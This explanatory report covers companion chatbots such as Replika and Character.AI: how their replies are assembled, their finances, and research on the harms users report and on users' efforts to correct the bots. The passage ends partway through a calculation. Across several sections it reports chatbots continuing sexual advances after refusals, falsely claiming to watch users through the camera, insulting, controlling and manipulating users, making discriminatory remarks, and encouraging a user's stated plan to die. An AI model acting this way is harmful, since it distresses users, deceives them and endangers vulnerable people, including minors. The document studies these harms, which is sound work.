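# Companion Chatbots and Corporate Responsibility: Harms That Users Report and the Safeguards Asked of Companies

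## What is a companion chatbot, and who controls how it behaves?

A companion chatbot is an AI system that holds human-like conversation and can sustain a relationship with a user over many sessions, as a friend, romantic partner, confidant or fictional character. Simple versions existed for decades, but they became far more fluent once companies built them on large language models, the text-generating systems that also underlie ChatGPT. Millions of people now use them. Some users have reported unwanted sexual advances, threats, long efforts to correct a bot's behaviour, and grief after a company altered or closed the product. These reports have led to a dispute over what the companies owe their users, and part of the dispute is about who can change what a chatbot writes.

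### Companion apps and general assistants

Replika, which the San Francisco company Luka released in 2017, gives each user a companion to name and customise. On Character.AI, which opened to the public in 2022, users write characters, many of them versions of celebrities or fictional figures, and publish them for other people to talk to. Chai, launched in 2021, also offers a feed of characters made by its users. In *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* (March 2026), Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, reports that companies market such products as sources of friendship, emotional support and romance, and as a remedy for loneliness.

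General assistants such as ChatGPT are marketed differently, but people use them in some of the same ways. In a survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17, eSafety found that 79% had ever used an assistant or a companion app, while only 8% had used a companion app. Of those who had used either, 54% had done so for what the regulator classed as "companion-type purposes", a broad category that includes advice about physical health. A smaller share of these users, 22%, had chatted about feelings or challenges in their lives. That is about 17% of all the children surveyed, roughly twice the share who had ever used a companion app, so much of this talk must take place on general assistants.

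Only a minority of people still use general-purpose assistants for emotional conversation. Scientific American's 2025 article *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* describes a trial that the MIT Media Lab ran with OpenAI on nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users, of whom only a small group had personal or emotional conversations. But ChatGPT has many more users than any companion app, and even a small share of them may be a large number of people. A definition based on marketing would leave these people out, so the term "companion chatbot" is most useful when it covers any system that can sustain an emotional relationship with a user, whether or not a company sells it for that purpose, though statutes have their own definitions.

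### How a chatbot produces one reply

Four parties can influence a chatbot's reply. The *model developer* trains the language model. The *operator* is the company that offers the chatbot to the public, and it may or may not have built the model. On apps such as Character.AI and Chai, a *creator* writes the character. The *user* is the person talking to the chatbot.

Suppose a user types "I had an awful day" to a character that a stranger wrote. The operator's software may first run the message through an input filter, which checks for forbidden words or uses a classifier, a smaller model that sorts text into categories such as "self-harm". If the message passes, the software adds it to a longer document and sends all of it to the language model.

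The model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The software picks one token based on those probabilities, adds it to the document and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The pick is usually partly random, so the same message can get a warm reply one time and a strange one the next. The probabilities depend on the text in the document and on the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers set during training. The model stores nothing between replies, so a companion can reliably mention the user's sister by name only if the name is in the document.

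The model developer controls the parameters, as does the operator if it trains the model further. eSafety required Character.AI, Chai, and two smaller services, Nomi and Chub AI, to say where their models came from as of September 2025. The table gives the share of each operator's models by origin.

| Operator | Its own models | Commercial models as released | Commercial models, already fine-tuned | Models fine-tuned by online communities |
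|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 33% | none | 52% | 15% |
| Chai | 44% | 22% | 33% | none |
| Nomi | 17% | 67% | none | 17% |
| Chub AI | none | none | none | 100% |

These percentages count models, including some that only produce speech or check content for safety, and don't measure how many conversations ran on each. A company's "own" model may also depend on other companies. Nomi told the regulator that it does no initial training, so its proprietary model began as someone else's. Chai relied on an outside partner to host one of its proprietary models and run the safety checks on it. eSafety points out that an operator that takes a model from elsewhere may not know what data it was trained on, but the operator can still train the model further and filter its inputs and outputs.

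The document opens with instructions. The operator writes some of them in a system prompt, a standing text that sets the chatbot's role, tone and limits. Others describe the persona, the character the chatbot plays, including its name, personality, backstory, greeting and often sample dialogue. On Character.AI, the character's creator writes most of the persona, and a user who picks the character from a public list may know little of what it contains. On Replika, the user shapes the persona from options the company offers. In either case, the operator can add to the persona. After the period the regulator examined, Nomi added what it called a "hidden, always present, and expanded system instruction" to the section of each companion's profile that sets its boundaries. The instruction told the model to reject child sexual exploitation material and encouragement of self-harm.

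Stored memories are short notes, such as "has a sister called Ana", that the user has typed in or the software has extracted from earlier chats. Scientific American describes users who write a backstory for a companion, giving it "memories" of events that never happened. Users can often add or delete notes, but the operator decides how many to keep and which ones to insert before each reply.

The rest of the document is the recent conversation. Its length is limited because a model can process only a certain amount of text at a time, called its *context window*. In a window of 8,000 tokens, for example, if the instructions, persona and memories use 1,500 and the software reserves 500 for the reply, 6,000 remain for the conversation. That is enough for the last 100 messages at 60 tokens each. A request the user made 150 messages ago would no longer be in the document, unless the software saved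 it as a memory or included it in a summary. The model developer sets the maximum size of the window, and many current models accept far more than 8,000 tokens. The operator chooses how much of the window to use, and has a reason to use less than the maximum because longer documents cost more to process.

The operator may filter a reply before the user sees it. Practice varied widely among the four services in the third quarter of 2025. Character.AI told eSafety that it ran classifiers over the output of all its relevant models, and that users saw a pop-up warning when it filtered a reply. Nomi did not check for pornography in the output of a third of its models, including its main proprietary one, and Chub AI had no output checks of this kind. When Chai's software flagged a user's message as inappropriate, a different model wrote the answer, so for that turn the user would be talking to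 another system under the same character's name. Chai and Chub AI also gave users a switch for sexual and other adult content, one of the few direct controls users have over what gets through.

The operator is the only one of the four parties that can intervene at every step. The model developer sets the starting point, and the creator supplies a script. The user can change the conversation, some of the notes and whichever settings the operator provides. An operator can also change the product overnight without anyone's agreement, as Replika's did in 2023 when it removed erotic conversation.

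### Two meanings of "training"

Users often say they are training their companion, and companies say they train their models, but the two activities affect different parts of the system.

A user who writes "don't call me baby" adds a line to the document. While it remains there, that line makes the model less likely to use the word, though the persona's instructions and any earlier messages in which the character used it can counteract this. If an app lets users edit a reply, an edit has a similar effect because the model then continues from the corrected version. Both methods steer the model without changing its parameters. They affect only one conversation, or one user's companion if the software stores the correction as a memory.

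Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters. A company collects many example conversations, or pairs of replies with the better one marked, and uses them to adjust the model so that the preferred kind of reply becomes more probable. The change affects everyone whose chats run on that model, and deleting a conversation does not undo it. Users cannot fine-tune the model from inside a chat.

The two activities are easy to confuse because they are connected. Every operator that eSafety examined except Chub AI was using its users' past conversations, individually and in bulk, to fine-tune models. A thumbs-down or a one-star rating can therefore influence the model. But the company chooses which ratings and chats to use, when to use them and what counts as an improvement, and one person's corrections are pooled with those of many other users, some of whom will have wanted the opposite.

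### Subscriptions, advertising and time in the app

Most companion apps let people chat for free and charge for extras. Scientific American reports that subscriptions tend to cost $10 to $20 a month and give users more control over a companion's looks, traits or voice. Replika users can have a companion as a friend for free but must pay for relationship types such as "partner" or "spouse". eSafety notes that Chai now requires a subscription from anyone in Australia who wants to chat.

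From January to March 2026, AI companion apps earned $150 million on mobile devices, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). In the same months of 2023, they had earned less than a twelfth of that.

Character.AI has the most detailed public accounts because it went bankrupt. The company announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it had filed for court protection on October 12, 2026, and was keeping the platform running while it sought a buyer. Its chief executive then swore a declaration about its finances. Rijo's *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (2026) reports that subscriptions brought in about $2.8 million in August 2026, and advertising, which the company had introduced only in mid-2025, brought in about $2.5 million.

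The longer a person stays in the app, the more advertisements the operator can show, and a person who returns every day is presumably more likely to pay for a subscription and keep it. Claire Boine, a law researcher who tried Replika, told Scientific American that the app sent her a message saying "I miss you" and offering a selfie two minutes after she downloaded it.

But longer chats also cost the operator money, because every reply takes computing power. Character.AI spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August 2026, according to PYMNTS, or about $7 million a month. Spread over the 12 million monthly users that the company reported, that is about 58 cents per user per month, against revenue of about 44 cents in August. At those rates, an operator loses money on an average user even before paying staff. Longer chats help it only if they bring in more from advertising and subscriptions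 than the extra replies cost, so it is too simple to say, as many do, that companion companies profit from every additional minute. They do have a strong reason to seek profitable use and to reduce the cost of each reply. Character.AI reduced that cost partly by changing its models. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), relaying the news site 404 Media's account of the declaration, quotes the chief executive on a move from developing the company's own foundation models towards further training of "open-weight" ones, whose parameters other developers have published for anyone to download.

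### How many people use them, and why

Published user numbers differ by a factor of ten or more, mostly because they measure different things. The most dependable recent figure for a single service comes from Character.AI's sworn declaration, which gives about 12 million monthly active users (people who used the service within a month). Another filing in the same case, which Rijo also cites, gives about 163 million current and past users. Together, these figures imply more than twelve past users for every active one.

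Earlier counts were higher. In a complaint against the company in January 2026, the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) put monthly active users at over 20 million and monthly website visitors at over 180 million. In *一家AI明星公司申请破产*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 刘 (2026) reports that a former chief executive had also cited more than 20 million users, with an average of 75 minutes a day. The average in the declaration is 120 minutes. Casual users may have left while more devoted ones stayed, or the company may have measured differently. Rijo notes that it is unclear from the filing whether its figures date from before or after the company barred under-18s from open-ended chat, a restriction it began to phase in during October 2025.

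Figures for the industry as a whole are less firm. Scientific American reported in 2025 that more than half a billion people had downloaded products such as Replika and Xiaoice, a Chinese companion chatbot, and that tens of millions used them every month. The monthly figure comes from the companies, and the download figure doesn't show how many people kept using the products.

Loneliness seems to explain only part of the appeal. When MIT Media Lab researchers surveyed 404 regular users of companion apps, 12% said they were drawn to the apps to cope with loneliness, and 14% used them to discuss personal issues and mental health. Most use was moderate, with only 15% logging on every day and more than 90% saying that a session lasted less than an hour. These figures are hard to reconcile with Character.AI's two hours a day, though a few very heavy users can raise an average well above what is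 typical, and the survey relied on people's own estimates. Many other people use the apps for entertainment, to act out a story with a favourite character. Some users do become deeply attached. Jaime Banks, a communication researcher at Syracuse University, heard from dozens of users of the Soulmate app as it was closing in 2023. Many told her that they had started using it after a loss or a period of isolation, or described themselves as introverted or autistic. They knew that the chatbot was not a person, but had found it a more satisfying friend than the people they had met.

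## What do users report when a companion chatbot makes them feel unsafe?

Users describe sexual advances that carry on after they refuse, threats of violence, insults, and messages claiming that the chatbot can see them through the phone's camera. The most detailed evidence concerns Replika and comes from what people have written, unprompted, on the Google Play store and the Reddit forum r/replika. In 2026 researchers also published interviews and tests that cover other apps. Together this work shows clearly what happens to some users, but it is weak evidence of how often it happens.

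### Eight hundred reviews of Replika

Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced sexual harassment*, examined complaints that Replika users had left on Google Play. They started with 154,315 reviews, removed 51,730 because of their length, and kept the 35,105 negative reviews among the rest. The language model GPT-3.5 then flagged 1,040 of these as possible complaints about sexual harassment. Human readers checked the flagged reviews and rejected 240, which left 800.

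Two of the researchers drew up 13 labels, or codes, for what the reviewers described. They separately coded the same 10% of the reviews, then discussed their disagreements and refined the definitions. After three such rounds, each with new reviews, their agreement ranged from 0.64 to 1.0 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. One of them then coded the rest alone. The table lists the main codes, and their shares overlap because a review could have more than one code.

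| What the review described | Reviews | Share of the 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment, with too little detail to classify | 317 | 40% |
| Sexual behaviour that persisted despite objections | 177 | 22% |
| Worries about privacy or about children using the app | 111 | 14% |
| Unwanted sexual photos, or requests for the user's photos | 106 | 13% |
| Sexual approaches tied to a paid upgrade | 93 | 12% |
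| A safeguard that failed | 85 | 11% |
| Sexual behaviour very early in the acquaintance | 79 | 10% |
| The reviewer's own statement that they were a minor | 21 | 3% |

The vaguest code is also the largest, at 317 reviews, because many reviews on Google Play are only a line long. Persistence appears in 177 (37%) of the other 483 reviews, which gave some detail. The chatbot kept making advances after these reviewers told it "no" or "stop", voted down its replies, or explained that they were not interested. When one mentioned being in a relationship, the chatbot threatened to tie the reviewer up.

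Complaints about photos and about paid upgrades often describe the same event. The chatbot sent a blurred but recognisably sexual picture, and the app then offered a subscription that would reveal it. One reviewer received such an offer at the seventh message, along with a claim that the companion had missed them. Other reviewers said the chatbot pressed them for pictures of themselves. When one asked why, it replied that it needed to check their location.

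The 85 reports of failed safeguards matter because Replika did give users ways to set limits. They could downvote a reply, use a stop phrase, or choose a relationship type such as friend, sibling or mentor. Some had chosen "brother" specifically to avoid flirtation, or had paid for a non-romantic setting, but the chatbot flirted with them anyway. Users who had bought the romantic setting also complained of unwanted aggression. Live Science's *Replika AI chatbot is sexually harassing users, including minors, new study claims* notes that Replika's website tells users they can "teach" the chatbot to behave properly, and that the company did not respond to a request for comment. *Uncovering Contradictions in Human-AI Interactions* (Razi and Namvarpour, 2024), an earlier analysis of Replika reviews, called it unrealistic to expect users to train the AI.

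The 21 reviewers who said they were minors include one in elementary school. Some reviews describe sexual role-play that continued after the user had told the chatbot they were under age. The researchers noticed that these reviewers expressed disgust more than fear. Nobody can verify an age given in an app review, but the count of 21 could also be too low, since most reviewers don't mention their age.

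### Panic, lost sleep and the camera

Reviewers expressed fear most clearly when the chatbot's messages seemed to reach outside the app. One reported numerous panic attacks and sleepless nights because the chatbot had said it would chase them. Another had installed Replika to help with anxiety and wrote the review while crying. The study gives no separate count of people who reported panic or lost sleep. Their reviews are among the 111 about privacy and children, many of which describe milder unease.

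Several users wrote that the chatbot had told them it was watching through their camera. One wrote that it said it had recorded a video and would send it later, but no video arrived. Namvarpour and colleagues attribute these messages to hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce fluent but false statements. A model predicts likely text, and "I can see you" is a plausible line in an intimate conversation or a frightening story, so a model can write it without access to a camera.

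But a user has no easy way to check that. Replika also had features that let people share their surroundings with the companion, so some users may well have given the app access to the camera, which would make the claim easier to believe. A few reviewers decided that a member of staff was typing the replies and spying on them. They were almost certainly wrong, but they were no less frightened, and a person who believes that a stranger has watched them undress can suffer real distress even if no one did.

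### A name for the behaviour

Namvarpour and colleagues propose the term *AI-induced sexual harassment* for sexual behaviour by an AI system that is "unwanted, unwelcome, and inappropriate" and that crosses a user's boundaries, distresses them or makes the app a hostile place to be. They divide it into three forms, borrowed from research on harassment between people:

- *Gender harassment* is content that demeans or objectifies people because of their sex.
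- *Unwanted sexual attention* covers advances that the system starts, or continues after the user objects.
- *Sexual coercion* means pressure to take part, for example through a paywall or a role-play that the user cannot get out of.

The definition is based on what the user experiences and does not require intent, which a chatbot presumably lacks. It can therefore be applied to chatbots, but it is also broad, because one clumsy compliment that upsets someone could qualify. The behaviour most resembles human harassment in cases of unwanted attention, where another advance after a clear refusal looks much the same from a chatbot as from a person. The resemblance is weaker for coercion, because a Replika user can delete the app, while an employee who refuses a manager may lose a job. Namvarpour and colleagues answer that some people depend on the app for emotional support and put up with the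 behaviour to keep it. That is plausible for some of the reviewers, such as the one who came to Replika with anxiety, though short reviews can't show how many felt trapped.

The researchers also point out that a human harasser has a limited number of targets, while one model can send unwanted messages to thousands of people at once. They argue that the company should be legally liable and that designers should build the product around consent.

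### What the review numbers support

The 800 reviews make up about 0.5% of all reviews collected and 2.3% of the negative reviews analysed, but neither figure is the share of Replika users who experienced harassment.

Drexel University's press release about the study, *What Happens When a Companion Chatbot Crosses the Line?*, reports that "22% of users" experienced a persistent disregard for their boundaries. That figure is a share of 800 reviews, all selected because they complained of harassment. The data don't show that more than one in five Replika users had this experience, though a reader of the press release could easily conclude that.

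The selection also included some reviews wrongly and missed others, and the researchers measured only the first kind of error. Human checkers found that 23% of the reviews GPT-3.5 flagged were false positives, and removed them. The check could not show how many genuine complaints the model had missed among the roughly 34,000 negative reviews it did not flag. If the model caught four in five genuine complaints, the total would be about 1,000, and if it caught half, about 1,600. The search also left out about 67,000 reviews that were long enough to keep but not negative, and users who liked the app overall might still have mentioned an unwelcome advance.

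A larger problem is that people choose whether to write a review. Suppose that 2% of users experience unwanted sexual behaviour, and that 1% of all other users post a review. If 5% of the affected users write about it, their complaints make up about 9% of all reviews. If only 0.25% write about it, because most are too embarrassed or just delete the app, the share is about 0.5%. The same rate of harassment can therefore produce very different shares of reviews, and nobody outside the company knows how likely affected users are to write. Namvarpour and colleagues warn that public complaints may overrepresent bad experiences, and that the reviews contain no information about the writers' sex, age or background.

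*Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of five companion apps, searched Google Play reviews for mentions of several kinds of behaviour and most often found technical problems, such as freezing and crashing. People use negative reviews to ask for repairs. They may find a review less suited to describing a frightening conversation, or they may write one because they have no other way to reach the company.

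The reviews are better evidence on timing, because monthly changes depend less on who writes reviews. Complaints of sexual harassment go back to Replika's appearance on Google Play in 2017 and peaked at 2.97% of a month's reviews. The preprint of the Drexel study dates that peak to December 2023, but this must be a slip for December 2022. Its data end in October 2023, and its timeline links the peak to December 2022, when Replika's male avatars gained the ability to send erotic selfies. The preprint also places the peak just before the press took up the story. The OECD's *Replika AI Companion App Accused of Unsolicited Sexual Advances and Harassment* (2023), an entry in its AI incident monitor, is dated 10 January 2023. A press report from the same period, kept in the AI Incident Database, mentions that many one-star reviews had appeared in Apple's App Store within the previous month.

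Reviews prompted by press coverage are unlikely to explain all of the rise, because it came before most of the coverage. The reviews are good evidence that the behaviour occurred, went on for years, and affected people who had chosen settings meant to prevent it.

### What the screenshots show

Replika users on Reddit often post screenshots of their chats, which preserve some of the actual words, while a review gives only the user's account. In *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) gathered posts from r/replika from March 2017 to March 2023 and used software to extract the text from the images. This gave them 35,390 conversation excerpts from 10,149 users.

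Two researchers read 2,000 randomly chosen excerpts and developed a taxonomy of 13 harmful behaviours in six categories. OpenAI's GPT-4o then sorted the remaining 33,390. The team reported harmful behaviour in 10,371 excerpts, 29% of the total, but the category counts in its table add up to 10,314. The table here uses those category counts.

| Category | Behaviours and number of instances | Share of harmful instances |
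|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | Sexual misconduct (1,678), antisocial behaviour (1,036), physical aggression (825) | 34% |
| Relational transgression | Disregard (1,358), control (639), manipulation (365), infidelity (314) | 26% |
| Misinformation | False or misleading claims about the world or about the chatbot itself (1,931) | 19% |
| Verbal abuse and hate | Verbal abuse (658), biased opinion (314) | 9% |
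| Substance abuse and self-harm | Substance abuse (468), self-harm and suicide (304) | 7% |
| Privacy violations | Actual or implied intrusion, such as monitoring the user (424) | 4% |

Sexual misconduct is the largest category apart from misinformation, and many excerpts match what the Google Play reviewers described. In one, the user writes "STOP", the chatbot asks whether it should stop, and the user has to say so again. Users in the privacy category report the same sense of surveillance, saying that Replika seemed to know their nicknames, clothes or routines without being told.

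The taxonomy also includes non-sexual harm. Replika called one user a failure, changed the subject when another said their daughter was being bullied, and advised a third to leave work early to spend more time with it. The smallest categories include some of the most dangerous replies. When one user wrote about a plan to die the next day, Replika encouraged them to do it mindfully.

"Harmful" is a broad label here, however. Zhang and colleagues counted potential harm as well as harm that users reported, so the total includes an exchange in which Replika took the French Open for a golf tournament. Some users had also set out to provoke it. A popular challenge on the forum was to hand the chatbot an imaginary weapon and see what it did. The researchers deal with this by asking who started the harmful behaviour and how directly the chatbot took part, which gives four roles:

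- A *perpetrator* starts the behaviour and carries it out, as when Replika insults a user without provocation.
- An *instigator* starts it and encourages the user to join in.
- A *facilitator* takes part in something the user began.
- An *enabler* approves of the user's idea, or lets it pass without objection.

A chatbot is a perpetrator when it makes an unwanted sexual advance and an enabler when it responds cheerfully to talk of suicide. The two harms would need different safeguards. A company can stop a chatbot from starting sexual conversations without interpreting the user's messages, but it can prevent the cheerful reply only if its software recognises that the user is talking about suicide.

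The 29% figure calls for even more caution than the shares from Google Play. The human coders found harmful behaviour in 454 of their 2,000 excerpts, or 23%. To bring the total to 10,371, GPT-4o must have flagged nearly 30% of the excerpts it sorted. Chance can't explain that gap between a random sample and the rest, so GPT-4o probably labelled excerpts harmful more readily than the human coders did. At the human coders' rate, the total would be about 8,000. Agreement between GPT-4o and the human coders on the 2,000 excerpts was acceptable but far from perfect, with a kappa of 0.66.

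More importantly, people post the conversations they find funny, touching or shocking and leave out the dull ones. Sexual misconduct appears in 4.7% of the posted excerpts, but its share of all conversations could be different. A screenshot can also begin after the user has steered the conversation, so it shows what the chatbot wrote but not always why.

*I tell him everything that I do*, a smaller study of a later period by Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues, draws on nearly 2,000 posts collected from the same forum in May 2024. The researchers, at two Danish universities and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, analysed 111 of the posts along with 4,401 comments, and stopped when further posts produced no new themes. Unlike the Drexel team, they did not select for complaints. They found people who felt less lonely and had a "safe space" to talk, as well as people the chatbot had hurt.

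Unwanted sexual advances are less prominent in this material than sudden coldness or hostility. One user was shaken when their companion declared its love and immediately began to talk about divorce. Another user agreed to a single violent act in a role-play, but the chatbot kept repeating it. Many people were instead angry that the company had restricted sexual content, which they felt had damaged their relationship with the chatbot. Henriksen and colleagues used posts from 2024 and the most popular posts from 2023, so most date from after Luka began to filter erotic role-play in February 2023. The filter may explain some of the difference, but so could the smaller sample and the different selection method.

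Researchers analysed the Google Play reviews and the Reddit screenshots separately, and in both, users report that Replika ignored refusals. This overlap makes it very unlikely that the reports are mostly invented or misread. Neither source is a representative sample, because both depend on people who chose to write, and the Reddit studies cover only users engaged enough to join a forum about the app. Some people may also have posted in both places.

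### Other apps

Research on other companions has found the same kinds of behaviour. In interviews for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), the most pervasive harm that people said they had already suffered was sexual, violent or otherwise distressing content that they had neither started nor wanted. One participant, who was not using companions mainly for sex, deleted a Nomi companion after two or three weeks because of its behaviour, then encountered unwanted sexualisation on several other platforms. Another reported lasting nightmares after companions brought up sexual violence mid-conversation without warning. When interviewees discussed their concerns more generally, though, they most often mentioned how addictive the apps were.

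*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) draws on interviews about leaving an AI companion, and its accounts of control and threats are more serious than most in the Replika reviews. One woman's companion called her an idiot and told her not to wear a dress to a party because it would attract attention. When she tried to end the relationship, it begged her not to leave and spoke of self-harm and suicide. A user had based the companion on a character in a novel who had a mental illness, which may have made such replies more likely. Another participant said her companion made every subject sexual and repeatedly accused her of being unfaithful, so she had to keep explaining herself. People who have decided to leave are more likely than most users to have had a bad time, and these interviews offer little evidence about those who stayed content.

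Teenagers also report chatbots ignoring their refusals. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, uses the Drexel group's term for a case in which the chatbot continued after an explicit refusal. It describes this as particularly worrying for teenagers, who are still learning what to expect from intimacy. In some exchanges, the chatbot also overrode the user's stated gender or sexual identity.

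Researchers now test chatbots for these behaviours. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a safety evaluation for AI companions, uses several categories close to those of Zhang and colleagues. Its definition of sexual misconduct includes advances that continue after a user asks the chatbot to stop. The overlap shows agreement about which behaviours to look for, but not how often they happen.

The available counts of how often this happens on other apps have the same weakness as those for Replika. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance between people and AI, classes 665 posts, or 20%, as being about risky or undesired chatbot behaviour. These include many reports of unsolicited or exaggerated advances, but also complaints that a companion had forgotten a wedding date or become less sexual than before. Few of the people who wrote about the sexual side thought their companion got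 it right. An operator that reduced sexual content for everyone would therefore satisfy some of these users and upset others. A companion that reliably stopped when told to would address the complaint about ignored refusals without taking anything from users who want such content.

Tests with simulated users avoid the problem of who chooses to complain, because researchers record every reply. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) describes a test that began on Replika and moved to Character.AI, where nine artificial users went through 25 scenarios and produced 1,586 pairs of messages. The testers chose two popular, neutral characters and avoided ones named "Toxic Girlfriend" or "Alice the Bully", which would have increased the amount of harm. About 47% of the replies were neutral in tone and another 15% were caring, so ordinary conversation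 with these characters was much calmer than complaints would suggest. But tone is a limited measure of safety, since a caring reply can still ignore a user's refusal, and the test left out the characters that seem most likely to frighten someone.

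## Why do users have to correct or retrain their chatbot, and does it work?

Some Replika users told the chatbot to stop or downvoted its replies, but it carried on. Users of other companion chatbots describe correcting a chatbot because it has insulted them or drifted from the character they wanted, seeing it improve, and later having to correct it again. Corrections often work for a while, but there is little evidence that they last, and the way language models generate replies makes it likely that many will stop working.

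In *User-Driven Value Alignment*, Fan, Pei and colleagues (2025) gave this name to the practice of users identifying and challenging output they consider harmful, and trying to bring the chatbot closer to their own values. Developers normally align a model's values by training it to follow general principles such as being helpful and harmless. The researchers wanted to know what happens when users attempt this themselves, with a companion they are often fond of.

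### The remarks users object to

The team collected 77 social media complaints about chatbots' discriminatory remarks. The complaints came from seven platforms, including Reddit, TikTok and the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. The team then interviewed 20 people who had posted such complaints and tried to correct the chatbot. The interviewees were aged 18 to 38, lived in six countries, and had used companion apps at least five hours a week for more than six months.

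Each interview lasted one to two hours and included tasks in which participants thought aloud. They first went back to the companion that had offended them and tried to correct it. They then looked for a new conversation that might produce discriminatory remarks and tried again.

Fan and colleagues sorted the remarks into six types: misogyny, bias against LGBTQ+ people, and prejudice about appearance, disability, race and social class. Misogyny appeared in 48 of the posts and anti-LGBTQ+ bias in 30, a total of 78, so some posts must have contained both. One chatbot refused to listen to a user because she was "just a woman". Another described throwing a disabled user's crutches out of the window during an argument. A third rejected an interviewee for being poor, then said it loved them after they wrote that years had passed and they were now a billionaire.

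The researchers chose posts that were detailed and had generated discussion, so these counts don't show how common each kind of remark is.

### Machine, baby or cosplayer

Interviewees explained the remarks in three ways, and most used more than one. Seventeen described the chatbot as a *machine* and blamed its training data, its design or its developers. All 20 described it at some point as a *baby*, which learns from the people around it and can pick up bad habits. Eleven described it as a *cosplayer*, a performer in costume whose prejudices belong to the role.

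All three views are partly right. Training data affects what a model is likely to write, and a persona such as "playboy" or "domineering CEO" makes some insults more likely. The comparison to a baby fits what happens within a chat, though the chatbot's lessons last only while they remain in the text the model is given. Some interviewees also feared that badly behaved users were corrupting a chatbot they shared, which can happen if the company fine-tunes the model on those users' chats.

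Users' beliefs about what a chatbot is affect how they try to correct it. Fan and colleagues link seeing it as a machine to technical fixes, seeing it as a baby to argument, and seeing it as a cosplayer to changes in the role, though they found that people did not always follow this pattern.

### Seven ways to correct a chatbot

The table lists the seven strategies. The third column is based on how a chatbot assembles the document that the model reads, and the last column shows what interviewees believed.

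| Strategy | Users out of 20 | What it changes | How long users thought it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtrack, regenerate or rewrite | 11 | Deletes or replaces part of the conversation | Briefly, and the remarks often returned |
| Give a low rating | 9 | Usually nothing in the current chat, but the company may use it in later training | One rating did little, but many might help |
| Reason or preach | 11 | Adds the user's arguments and the chatbot's answers to the conversation | Often a long time, with patient repetition |
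| Persuade gently | 6 | Adds calm, considerate messages that the model tends to match | Longer than a technical fix, but not on a new account |
| Express anger | 7 | Adds an objection and often a demand for an apology | Mixed, with some successes and some failures after hours |
| Change the character's settings | 8 | Rewrites the persona | Offensive remarks became less likely, but old chats could still have an influence |
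| Step out of character | No total given | Adds an instruction marked as being outside the story | A short time, often just long enough for an apology |

The first row combines several actions. Six people backtracked, which deletes the conversation from a chosen point onwards. Six people, including one who also backtracked, regenerated the chatbot's reply or rewrote it themselves. A regenerated reply is drawn from the same probabilities as the first, so it may be just as bad. Rewriting seemed to work better, and one interviewee noticed that the chatbot gradually began to imitate the rewritten replies.

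Unlike deleting the insult, arguing with the character leaves it in the document and adds the argument underneath. This could prompt the model to return to the subject, but it also adds many lines in which the character agrees to behave better. That may be why interviewees thought the effects of reasoning and gentle persuasion lasted longer than those of deletion. One estimated that the character's introduction and opening lines determined about 80% of its personality at first and the conversation 20%, and that these shares reversed as the chat went on. The percentages are a guess, but the conversation does come to fill most of the document. The same user found that the character made discriminatory remarks again when they used a new account, as one would expect if the model itself had not changed.

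Changing the settings should last longer than the other methods a user controls, because the software normally sends the persona with every message. One interviewee added descriptions about being polite and respecting women, and saw fewer offensive remarks. But users may not be able to edit a character that someone else published.

Users step out of character by writing "OOC" in brackets, a convention from online role-play, followed by a request to stop. They also write bracketed reminders to return to the story, or stage directions in which the character starts to realise its mistake. The chatbot often apologises at once, but one interviewee pointed out that the apology comes from "the AI behind the character" and that the character's prejudice is still there.

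### Did the corrections really work?

Fan and colleagues measured only perceived effects, mostly short-term ones. They observed some corrections, but they didn't compare corrected chats with similar uncorrected ones or test the same chatbots weeks later.

A comparison with users who did nothing would matter because people correct a chatbot just after an unusually bad reply. Replies are partly random, so the next few would often be better even without a correction. An interviewee who scolds the chatbot and then gets a polite answer could easily give the scolding too much credit. The sample also includes only experienced users who cared enough to post a complaint and try to fix the chatbot, so it leaves out people who deleted the app instead.

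A later study has a more impressive number but the same weakness. In *How Do Users Negotiate Harmful Value Conflicts with AI Companions?*, Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2024) asked 22 users to spend a week settling arguments with characters on Character.AI and Talkie, another companion app. The researchers wrote 40 scenarios based on real complaints, and a browser extension called Minion suggested replies in various styles. Participants completed 274 conversations and left only 16 unresolved, which would be a success rate of 94%.

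The researchers warn against reading it that way. Participants judged for themselves whether the character had changed its behaviour, apologised and shown respect for their values, and the study did not count later recurrences of the problem. An apology is weak evidence because a language model will often write one when asked. Participants were also working through assigned scenes for $2 each, which is very different from being insulted by a companion of several months.

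### What correction costs the user

Even the successful repairs took work. Conversations in the Minion study averaged 23.5 messages, counting both sides, and the longest had 81. Xiao and colleagues found that having to restate a boundary repeatedly put continuing emotional strain on users.

Arguments outside the study could last much longer. One of Fan and colleagues' interviewees fought with a chatbot for an hour. Two others argued for several hours without changing the chatbot's attitude, and one of them was left "mentally and physically exhausted". Another person lost their temper and got the result they wanted, but felt indignant afterwards.

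Deleting the offending part of a chat is quicker, but it can remove things the user values. Backtracking removes everything after the chosen point, so a user who goes back a long way may lose weeks of shared history. One interviewee, who typically talked to one companion for about three months, said erasing the conversation would destroy happy memories and a bond they had worked hard to build. Another compared it to making a boyfriend forget several months because of something he had said in anger. A third knew deleting the chat would solve the problem but couldn't bring themselves to do it.

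The easiest fix for a casual user can therefore be the hardest for someone attached to the companion. Attached users are also likely to be hurt more by the original remark. One interviewee, who had few friends offline, said a discriminatory comment from an AI boyfriend felt like a betrayal by a friend.

### Why a correction fades

The simplest reason is that old messages drop out of the context window. Suppose the window holds 8,000 tokens, the software reserves 1,000 for instructions and the next reply, and each message takes 100. These figures are invented, but the calculation is the same for any window:

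(8,000 − 1,000) ÷ 100 = 70 messages

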